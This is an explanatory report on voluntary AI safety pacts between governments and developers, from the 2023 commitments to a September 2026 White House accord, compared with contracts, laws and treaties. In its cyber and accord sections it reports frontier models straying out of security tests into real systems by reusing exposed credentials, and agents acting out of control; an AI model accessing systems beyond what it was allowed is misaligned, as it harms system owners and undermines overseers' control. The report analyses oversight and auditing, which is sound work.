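# Voluntary safety pacts between governments and AI developers: what they bind, who can enforce them, and how they compare with binding agreements

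## What is a voluntary pact, and how does it differ from a contract, a law or a treaty?

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord), a one-page set of safety promises, at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described its commitments as voluntary. The accord places nobody under a legal duty, which leaves open what "morally binding" means.

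A voluntary pact is a set of promises that companies make in public under an arrangement with a government. The pact itself creates no new legal duty. Governments have used such pacts since 2023 to get safety promises from AI developers without passing a law, and the accord is the latest of them. Contracts, laws and treaties do create legal duties, though for different parties and with different consequences.

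| Instrument | Whom it binds | How the duty arises | Who may complain of a breach | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pact | Nobody in law; the signatories have given their word | No legal duty arises; companies make a public promise | Anyone, in the press or in politics | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps a stricter law later |
| Contract | The parties to it | The parties agree on an exchange | Usually only the other party | A court awards compensation or, less often, orders the party to perform |
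| Law (a statute) | Everyone within its terms, willing or not | A legislature enacts it | A regulator or prosecutor, and private people where the statute allows | Fines, court orders, sometimes prison |
| Treaty | The states that join it | States consent, usually by signing and ratifying | A state that the breach has injured | Reparation, or limited retaliation by the injured state |

The same promise can be made in a voluntary pact, a contract, a law or a treaty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists outside evaluation of a developer's safety controls among the "four layers of controls and auditing" in the 2026 accord. Under a voluntary pact, a company that skips the evaluation has broken its word, and rivals and newspapers can point that out. If a government department were buying the company's model under a contract that required the evaluation,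 the department could sue. A law could require every large developer to undergo the evaluation, including those that never came to the White House. Under a treaty, governments would promise one another to make their developers undergo it.

A pact is closest to a contract, because both begin with an agreement. But to enforce a contract, a court looks for an exchange, and American and English courts won't enforce a promise as a contract if both sides made clear that they intended no legal duty. Johnson's words at the signing ("a statement of principles", "commitments that are voluntary") would count against anyone who tried to enforce the accord as a contract. Other laws, such as those against deceiving customers, may still apply to what a signatory says and does.

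### How a treaty reaches a company

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how a treaty binds the states that join it. A state must carry out the treaty in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts with it. Only a state injured by a breach may complain, and before it brings an international claim, it or its citizens must try the remedies available inside the offending state. The offending state then owes reparation. It should restore the earlier situation if it can, and otherwise pay money for material harm or apologise for other harm. Because injured states often struggle to obtain reparation, international law also lets them take limited measures of their own, such as withdrawing trade concessions of equal value.

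Companies have no part in that procedure, because they did not consent to the treaty and the claims are made by one state against another. A company becomes bound when national law turns the state's duty into a duty for firms and people. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 partly to carry out the protocol, so an American manufacturer that produced too much of one of these chemicals would have broken that act and faced enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Courts in some countries, including the United States, apply certain treaties without a further statute, but even there the national constitution gives the treaty that effect. If a government joined an AI treaty and its legislature then did nothing, the government would usually be in breach, and developers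 in that country would have no new legal duties.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a document is a treaty or a pact is only a rough guide to how strong its commitments are. Some treaties are too vague for anyone to tell whether a state has broken them, while some non-binding declarations are very detailed. Abbott and colleagues therefore use three measures. Obligation is whether a promise creates a legal duty. Precision is how exactly the wording specifies what the promisor must do. Delegation is how far a third party may interpret the promise, settle disputes about it and enforce it. Each is a matter of degree, and each can be high while the others are low.

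Suppose a haulage firm's lorries pass a village school, and the firm tells worried parents that its drivers will go slowly. That promise is low on all three measures. The firm can make it more precise by promising that no lorry will exceed 20 miles an hour past the school between eight and four on school days. That leaves much less room for dispute about whether a driver has broken the promise, but if one drives past at 40, the only consequence for the firm is still embarrassment.

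Next, the firm lets a road-safety charity read the speed recorders in its cabs and publish what it finds, which is a small amount of delegation. The firm delegates much more if it agrees to accept the charity's ruling whenever the parents say a lorry was speeding and the driver denies it.

The firm takes on a legal obligation when it signs a contract with the village council, perhaps in return for the use of a council yard. Driving a lorry at 40 is then a breach of contract. The wording can still weaken the duty. "The firm will endeavour to" keep to 20 is weaker than "the firm will", and an exception for late deliveries might cover so many trips that the limit rarely applies. Abbott and colleagues find both weak wording and broad exceptions in real treaties. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, and most arms control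 agreements let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

In a country with working courts, a contract also involves more delegation, because a judge can interpret it and award damages. Binding agreements between states often don't involve more delegation. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, yet it gives almost no authority to any third party.

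A vague rule can constrain behavior more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may produce slower traffic than a limit of 55 miles an hour, if drivers normally go 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual. They rank obligation as the most important of the three measures, followed by delegation and then precision. A body with strong authority to interpret a vague rule can make it precise over time, as American courts have done with the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute that forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Without such a body, the party that made a vague promise usually decides what it meant. For AI pacts, the paper's most useful point may be that vague wording does the most damage when no outsider has the authority to interpret the promise.

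"Morally binding", then, describes a promise with no legal obligation behind it. When a state breaks a non-binding agreement, the others cannot take legal action, but they can still remind it of its promise and apply political pressure. Trump explained the phrase similarly when he said of the signatories that "their companies are at stake" and that they would be "policing each other". He was predicting what companies will fear, and the three measures cannot show whether he is right. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether legal rules change behaviour more than other promises do.

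They also observe that non-binding declarations can shape what people expect and so lead to more binding agreements later. The accord leaves room for this by referring loosely to future "laws or regulations". According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

### Why the pacts single out cyber and biological risk

AI pacts mainly concern frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Which models qualify changes within months, so a promise about them covers systems that did not exist when the companies made it.

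Such a model can do harm in two ways. The first is misuse, in which a person does harm with the model's help. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in cyberattacks that used AI since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and at lower cost. The second is unintended action, in which a model does harm by acting in ways nobody asked for. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

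Preventing misuse takes different precautions from keeping a model within the limits of a test. Against misuse, a developer can vet its users, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious patterns. These measures do little when the developer's own team is testing the model and it strays outside the test. The developer then has to confine the model and monitor what it does, and a company could fail at that while keeping every promise it made about misuse. People who want to misuse a model can also get around any pact. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks partly to cheap, capable open models, which anyone can download and run, and to illegal resellers of access to closed models.

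Cyberattacks and biological weapons stand out among possible misuses of AI because most people have lacked the expertise to attempt them. Few people can break into a well-defended network or build a virus from its genetic sequence, but anyone who can may hurt a very large number of others. A model that supplied the missing expertise would make such attacks possible for more people. The evidence that models now supply it is strong for cyberattacks and much weaker for biology.

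The cyber evidence comes largely from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built by experts, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

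The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the model to discover, and this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that AISI published on 1 December:

| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
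|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

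Some of the conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no human defenders were there to notice an intruder over 15 hours. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. But testing without safeguards is the right way to judge a pact, because it gives an idea of what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, and keeping them working is a large part of a developer's promise to prevent misuse.

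AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI both wrote this definition and applies it. Delegation would let someone else decide questions such as how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

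The most direct evidence for biology is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of these, 77 were assigned the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and participants had to work out the methods themselves. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

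Weaker evidence did favor the AI group. It did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance, and its members got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

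The trial does not rule out that models help novices. So few people finished in either group that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading it as a worst-case estimate, because the participants were beginners at using AI for this kind of work and the models date from mid-2025, well before the ones that broke into Zero Energy. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. For now, the argument for including biology in a safety pact rests more on how much harm one success could do than on any demonstration that a novice with a model can achieve it.

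## What did the pacts before September 2026 promise about cyber and biological misuse?

Companies had been making promises to governments about cyber and biological misuse for three years before they signed the 2026 accord. In 2023 they promised the Biden White House that they would test whether their models could help with biological weapons or hacking. The strongest promise of the period came at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies agreed not to build a model at all if they could not keep its risks within limits. That promise did not mention hacking or biological weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme that covers only hacking.

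### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the privacy group EPIC. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to learn what harm it could help someone do.

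The companies promised to red-team every major public release within the scope of the commitments, using their own staff and outside experts. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways a model might make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon. They would also give it to cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and to a model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and bias.

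The cyber item has a caveat that the biological item lacks. The companies noted that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and so "might be appropriate to include in a system". That is fair, since a security team looking for holes in its own network needs much the same skills as an intruder. But the caveat also allows a company to keep strong hacking capabilities that a red team finds in its model.

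The companies promised to test their models, but not to hold back any that did badly, and the text doesn't define a bad result. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight commitments sets a rule for what a company may release.

Another commitment covers unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can usually train away its refusals, so a theft would undo most precautions against misuse. The companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, watch for insiders who might leak the weights, and store them securely. A company can still publish its own model's weights, as Meta has done with Llama.

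The companies promised to publish a report for each significant new release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They would publish findings on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception makes sense because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one. But the company decides what the exception covers, and readers can't tell whether it left something out for safety or for its own convenience.

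Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, a sentence on scope limits it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. The models people were using at the time were therefore not covered. Whether later models are covered depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If the frontier moves, a company's new model is exempt whenever a rival has already released a stronger one. The list of named models favours the fixed date, but the companies gave nobody the authority to decide which reading applies.

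The word "overall" matters particularly for biology, because the red-teaming promise would not cover a small model trained only on genetic or protein sequences. Such a model might be of real use to someone designing a pathogen, but it would never be more powerful overall than GPT-4.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Of the six companies that later signed the 2026 accord, only xAI did not join the 2023 commitments.

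The September 2023 signatories agreed to a slightly different text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's. A company well behind OpenAI therefore had to red-team its next big model even if GPT-4 was still better. But these signatories had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which a company could read as permission to skip biology for a coding assistant.

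In both texts, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text specifies whose regulations count. A state or European law might be enough, and so might a law that covered hacking but not biology. A company that wanted to end its commitments could argue for any of these readings.

On the most natural reading, the 2023 commitments still stand. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but the commitments were never part of that order. They were the companies' own promises, which a president has no power to revoke. Congress has not passed a law that would trigger the ending clause either. The Biden White House collected the commitments and described them as "only a first step"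 towards binding rules, but the Trump administration has made its own arrangements.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second, more international pact at the AI summit they hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. All seven companies from the July 2023 pact signed, as did Cohere, IBM, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

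The Seoul signatories promised to act on bad test results, which the 2023 companies had not promised. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, sets out the procedure. Each company defines thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions, explains how it chose them, and gives examples. It then assesses whether a model has crossed or is approaching a threshold, and develops or deploys the model further only if it judges that the risk remaining after precautions is below the threshold. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

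Suppose a developer's biological threshold is that a model would enable someone with a biology degree to make a known pathogen. Its testers conclude that a new model can do this. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for help making pathogens, starts checking the identity of customers who ask about dangerous organisms, and tests again. If it thinks the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may release the model. If no precaution can bring the risk below the threshold, it must not release the model or continue developing it.

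The developer itself chooses the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it and whether the precautions work. Companies are supposed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". They can also revise their approach if they publicly announce the change and give reasons. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold can therefore move the threshold, publish an explanation and still comply with the pact's wording.

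There was a case for letting companies set their own limits. The science was still evolving, as the text acknowledges, and a government that fixed a threshold in 2024 might well have put it in the wrong place. Publishing the limits also gives outsiders something to check. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out the vaguest thresholds. In the British government's announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge individual companies. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. The two views are compatible, because published thresholds make a breach easier to see but don't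 determine who responds to it.

The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" and to "foreseeable use and misuse", but it never mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. The word "cybersecurity" appears only where the companies promise to protect their own model weights. A single paragraph reaffirms most of the 2023 promises, including red-teaming, but does not repeat the list of dangers that red teams should look for. A company that wrote careful thresholds for hacking and none for biology could therefore claim to have kept to the text, as long as it did not consider biological risk severe.

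Governments did name biology when the same summit closed. 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, "including in building biological and chemical weapons", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This agreement did not add to what companies had to include in their own thresholds.

The Seoul pact covers "highly capable general-purpose" models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company therefore drops out of scope if it falls behind as the frontier moves, and specialised biology models are never covered because they are not general-purpose. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which includes models they use only internally. This goes further than the 2023 commitments, whose red-teaming promise applies to public releases.

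Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. It also promised to be open about how it carries out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It should share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate". It must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

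The Seoul commitments have no end date and no clause under which regulation replaces them.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Under the 2023 and Seoul commitments, governments learn about a model mostly from what its developer tells them. CAISI, the US government's testing center, can examine models directly because developers have agreed to provide them.

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first of these agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center was then called the US AI Safety Institute, and under Biden it worked on tests, definitions and voluntary standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it and renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI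 signed on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. Meta, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, was not among them.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, describes how CAISI evaluates models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that Britain's AISI switched them off on its cyber ranges. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

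When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its new name in 2025, it told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. However, NIST's announcement refers only to "national security-related capabilities and risks" and doesn't break down the 40 evaluations by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how many dealt with biology.

The agreements themselves are also hard to judge from outside because the announcement doesn't give their terms. It mentions no duty to delay a release or fix a problem that CAISI finds. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers have delegated testing, in the terms of Abbott and colleagues, but still decide what to do with the results.

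CAISI used to publish some of its evaluation results. After the June 2026 executive order, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote a letter about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing them. By November it had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The center had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By then the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

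Some of the center's joint work still comes out through partners. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the center. Publishing a benchmark, which is a standard test, is different from publishing the government's view of how a particular company's model performed.

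### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, gave the leading role in testing to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The NSA is at the center of the order's two-stage scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities.

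Officials first develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold on them. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers may learn the results "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray point out that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, and nobody outside government gets the usual chance to comment on a proposed standard.

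The second stage is a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches.

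Under the order, the 30-day period ends at the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may come well before the public gets the model. Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, incorrectly described it as the 30 days before publication. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that allowed the government three days would be within the wording.

Nothing in the section on frontier models in Trump's order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government tests a model and finds it alarming, but the developer still wants to release it. It also gives developers no rights, so if officials kept a model for 45 days or let details leak, the company could not sue under the order and would have to rely on whatever separate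 confidentiality agreement it had made.

The order does not mention biology. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make pathogens would not be a covered frontier model. One likely reason for the omission is that advance warning is more useful in cyber defence. A bank that learns of a flaw in its software can often patch it within days, but a laboratory that learned of a model's skill with viruses would have no comparable fix. That may explain why the scheme to give defenders early access deals with hacking. It is a weaker reason for leaving biology out of the testing, because the results could still help the developer decide on safeguards.

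### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days, and they appear to have met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of the cyber tests, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On the morning of the 4 August briefing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, people familiar with the plans told the news site Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

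The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it briefed a group of companies on 4 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini found it unclear whether the draft was final. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Google had also attended and that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Their agreement does not mean that they have handed over a model, and there is no public list of companies that have. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

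Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people, so the details may be wrong. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but neither of those last two terms is clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. A mixture of officials, not a single agency, reviews it. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. If that is right, it would be one of the few measures in any of these pacts to restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

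The framework seems not to cover models with openly published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This gap is awkward for a scheme about hacking, because Britain's NCSC attributes part of the falling cost of attacks to open models. The exclusion might also harm American firms that make open models. Some told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

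The secrecy has drawn complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected from the other side of the debate, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order bans mandatory licensing, but Thierer's complaint has some merit. Ropes & Gray likewise expects that a voluntary scheme joined by most large companies could become the standard that everyone else has to meet.

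The government had also just shown that it had other means. In June, Forlini reports, it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month. These reviews took place before the framework existed. A developer deciding in August whether to volunteer its next model would have had the Anthropic case in mind, so the choice probably seemed less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

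### Where biology and cyber part ways

Between 2023 and 2026 the pacts shifted towards hacking, where the evidence of danger was stronger. The case for watching biology is no weaker than it was, however, because it rests on the scale of the possible harm. The June order covers only hacking, so CAISI's agreements are the only known arrangement through which the US government tests frontier models for biological risk before release. Those agreements depend on each developer's consent, and CAISI no longer publishes its findings.

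| Pact | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Which has fuller coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Red-teaming for help with finding and exploiting software flaws; companies may keep capabilities that are useful for defence | Red-teaming for help with developing, acquiring or using weapons; no similar caveat | Biology, slightly |
| Seoul commitments | Not named; covered if the company treats it as a severe risk | Not named; covered on the same condition, though 27 governments named biological weapons in a separate statement | Neither |
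| CAISI's agreements | Within CAISI's remit; number of evaluations and current results not public | Within CAISI's remit; number of evaluations and current results not public | Unknown |
| June 2026 order and framework | Classified benchmarks, government access for up to 30 days, early access for defenders | No provision in the order | Cyber, by a wide margin |

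## What does the White House accord of September 2026 require, and who oversees it?

The September 2026 accord brought biology back into the pacts after Trump's June order had dealt only with hacking. The signatories promised to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. They also promised to have outsiders check whether their safeguards work, which went further than the earlier pacts.

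The promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence apply to the frontier models that companies train and sell now, although the title suggests machines far beyond today's. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and "super intelligence" is the name he prefers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, therefore read "super intelligence" as a broad term for AI.

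### Four layers of checks

The first layer consists of controls inside the company. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, each company promised controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer wants) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The monitoring should run during both training and deployment, and the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

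The promise about unintended hacking is much stronger than the promise about biology. On biology, a company promises only to monitor its model, so if it finds that the model has become very good at designing pathogens, it has kept its promise whatever it does next. On hacking, the company promises a result, and a single model that gets out of a test and into somebody's server would break that promise. No developer can be sure of keeping it. Models from four of the six signatories reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

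The accord leaves the companies to decide whether "unintended" means unintended by the developer or by the user. If a criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's network and the model obeys, the user intended the break-in but the developer presumably did not. The stronger promise covers only models that act on their own if the user's intention counts, but it also covers a good deal of misuse if the developer's does.

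Developers can also monitor a deployed model only if it runs on computers they can observe. Meta and Nvidia have published the weights of some of their models, and they cannot monitor the downloaded copies. The accord has no separate rule for such models, so it is unclear how a company that publishes one could keep its promise to monitor it.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. At banks, traders manage the risks of their own trades, but other staff have long checked them, partly because a trader with a bonus at stake may be reluctant to look closely. An AI developer has a similar problem if the engineers who built a filter against dangerous requests also judge whether it works as a launch date approaches. The accord requires the company to "empower" the team, but that seems to allow a team that can only give advice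 as well as one that can stop a launch.

For the third layer, each company promised to "partner with" an independent external auditor or evaluator. Both the internal team and this outside party have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended".

Financial auditors ask separately whether a control is designed well enough to prevent the problem and whether it works in practice as designed. The accord requires the auditor to answer only the second question. Suppose a company designs a filter to catch nine in ten requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and the filter catches that many. The auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Whether the company should let one request in ten through is a more important question, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to ask it. A good auditor may well raise it anyway, though the company could reply that this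 was outside the job.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and it must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This may be the most useful part of the accord, because a safety team that management has ignored can bypass the chief executive and take its findings to directors who have the power to overrule management. How much this helps will vary by company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and also controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who overrule him.

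### What the signatories did not promise

The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or withhold its release. A company must monitor its model for biological risk, but whatever it finds, it is bound only by a general promise to resolve issues promptly. The company decides what counts as an issue and what resolves it.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed in Seoul to set risk thresholds for their models and stay within them. The accord doesn't cancel that promise, and the two pacts would work better together than either does alone, because the accord sets no limits of its own but provides the independent checks that the Seoul commitments lack. A company could ask its external auditor to assess whether its models stay within its Seoul thresholds, but none has promised to do so.

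The companies also didn't promise to publish their audits. Reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't provide for anyone outside the company, including the government, to receive them. This is hard to reconcile with the accord's stated purpose, which is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology as well as the companies themselves. A customer who knows only that an audit took place can't tell whether it found serious problems. Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret, since a list of weaknesses in their safeguards would help people get past them. But they could publish the auditor's name, the questions it asked and its overall conclusion without revealing much.

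The accord sets no penalty for a breach and no procedure for complaining about one. On the scales Abbott and colleagues use, legal obligation is absent and precision is low. Delegation is higher than in the Seoul commitments because an outsider examines the controls, but the outsider has no authority to settle what the promises mean.

The companies also made no promise about the speed of their work, so a company can put all four layers in place and train its next model as fast as before. Yet many of the executives who gathered in Washington had called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents acted out of control, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

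The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The accord doesn't require anyone to support such a law, and opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day of the signing. "These steps" are the four layers, so a law that codified only them would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own limits. The signatories also said they are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. In this respect the accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments, which the companies meant to keep only until regulation arrived.

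### Who signed and who stayed out

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed, but only the companies make commitments in the four layers.

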